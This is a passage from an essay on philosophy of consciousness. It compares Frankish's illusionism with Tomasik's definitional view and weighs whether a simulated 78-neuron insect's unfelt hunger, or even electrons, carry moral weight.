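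The philosopher Galen Strawson objects that if illusionists were right, nobody would ever have suffered. Frankish replies that biologists who denied that there was a vital force weren't claiming that nothing was alive. They had a different account of what life is, just as illusionists have a different account of what pain is. Strawson thinks this only attaches the word "consciousness" to something else. Chalmers would also say that the comparison fails, because life consists of functions such as metabolism and reproduction, while experience seems to be more than the functions around it. Illusionists therefore have to explain convincingly why experience seems that way.

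Like Frankish, Tomasik rejects any extra property, but he puts more emphasis on how we choose to define consciousness. He compares consciousness to justice. Once people agree on a definition of justice, they can investigate how just a society is, but they also argue about the definition. Likewise, we can find out everything that happens in the insect's network and still have to decide whether "feels hungry" should cover it. Frankish also revises the concept, but he presents illusionism mainly as a theory of what experience is and why people misunderstand it.

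The two also differ over the word "eliminativism". Frankish, in *Illusionism as a Theory of Consciousness*, avoids it because it suggests that belief in the inner quality is just a theoretical mistake. Tomasik uses it to mean that we should stop asking whether a creature is conscious and instead describe what its nervous system does. He doesn't deny that consciousness exists, and he thinks his view differs only in wording from the views that consciousness is a set of algorithms or that every physical process has some trace of it.

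Although we can choose the definition, some programs are still better candidates for hunger or pleasure than others. Tomasik imagines a short program with a variable called Pleasure, set to "infinity". He gives it little or no value, because nothing in it works like pleasure. The case for calling the insect hungry is stronger, because its circuit makes it look for food.

One might reply that people know what hunger feels like without a definition, because they can point to the feeling. Tomasik answers that pointing to one electron is enough to define electrons because they are all alike. Minds differ, so someone who points to their own hunger still has to decide how similar another creature's state must be to count as hunger. This is a good reason to expect unclear cases, possibly including the insect. It is a weaker reason to think that a starving person's own feeling is a matter of definition,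 because that feeling is the example they pointed to.

### Does unfelt hunger matter?

Suppose a programmer puts a simulated insect behind a wall, where it can smell food but never reach it. The insect searches until its energy runs out. If it feels nothing, it is not obvious that anything bad has happened. Tomasik (2013) observes that a recording of a baby's cry sounds awful even though no baby nearby needs help. Our pity for the insect may be a similar mistake.

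Unlike the recording, the insect is trying to get something, at least in a functional sense. Someone who thinks unmet wants are bad in themselves could say that the insect's failure matters even if it feels nothing. They would then have to explain why it doesn't matter when a robot vacuum cleaner can't reach its dock, or accept that it matters a little. Frankish can avoid this choice because he still bases moral value on consciousness, which he understands as a rich set of reactions. He would ask how rich the trapped insect's reactions are.

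Tomasik argues that even very simple systems deserve some weight, because every system resembles a conscious mind to some degree. He suggests comparing numbers of neurons, or their square roots, as one rough way to estimate how conscious insects are relative to humans. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, so about 1.1 billion of Beer and Chiel's simulated 78-neuron insects would equal one person by neuron count, but only about 33,000 would by square roots. A large computer could probably run 33,000 at once.

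These small weights differ from small probabilities. If Chalmers is right that feeling is a further fact, one could give each of a billion identical insects a one-in-a-million chance of feeling hungry. The expected number that feel hungry is then 1,000, but most likely none do, because whatever is true of one is true of all. On Tomasik's view, each insect certainly has a small weight, and the weights add up.

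The same reasoning extends to much simpler things. The universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ electrons, and Tomasik thinks their combined weight might matter morally. The notes of his conversation with Muehlhauser give 0.01% as an example of how well an electron might fit the concept "conscious". If moral weight equaled fit, electrons would outweigh all 8 billion people by a factor of about 10⁶⁶. Tomasik gives no figure for an electron's moral weight and says that moral weight may fall steeply as systems get simpler. But people would outweigh electrons in total only if each electron counted for less than about 10⁻⁷⁰ of a person.

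Muehlhauser objects that concepts don't work this way. Someone who loves brutalist architecture in Ukraine has no reason to love sea slugs a little, even though sea slugs must resemble those buildings somehow. By Tomasik's reasoning, everything would be a little bit of everything else. Tomasik replies that such faint resemblances matter only to someone trying to maximise something. An agent that wanted as many tables as possible would have to decide whether an enormous number of electrons, each very slightly like a table, was better than one real table. But it could decide that an electron is not a table at all, just as someone who wants to reduce suffering could decide that an electron doesn't suffer.

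Tomasik and Muehlhauser agree that, as a compromise, treating any weight below some limit as zero could bring their practical conclusions closer together. But it is hard to decide where to put the limit. If weight were measured by neuron count and the limit were one billionth of a person, a trillion insects with 78 neurons each would count for nothing, while a trillion with 87 neurons each would count for about 1,000 people. The features Muehlhauser requires would give a less arbitrary limit, but no one can say what they are.

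We also don't know what would be good or bad for the simplest systems. Tomasik admits that he can't tell whether smashing a rock makes any experiences in it better or worse, so giving rocks or electrons a huge total weight doesn't help us decide what to do. The simulated insect is easier to judge because its circuit works to end the shortage, so feeding it is at least a reasonable guess at what would help. Tomasik doesn't want suffering in fundamental physics to dominate his decisions. He lets several moral theories share the influence, like parties in a parliament, and some of those theories limit concern to complex animals.
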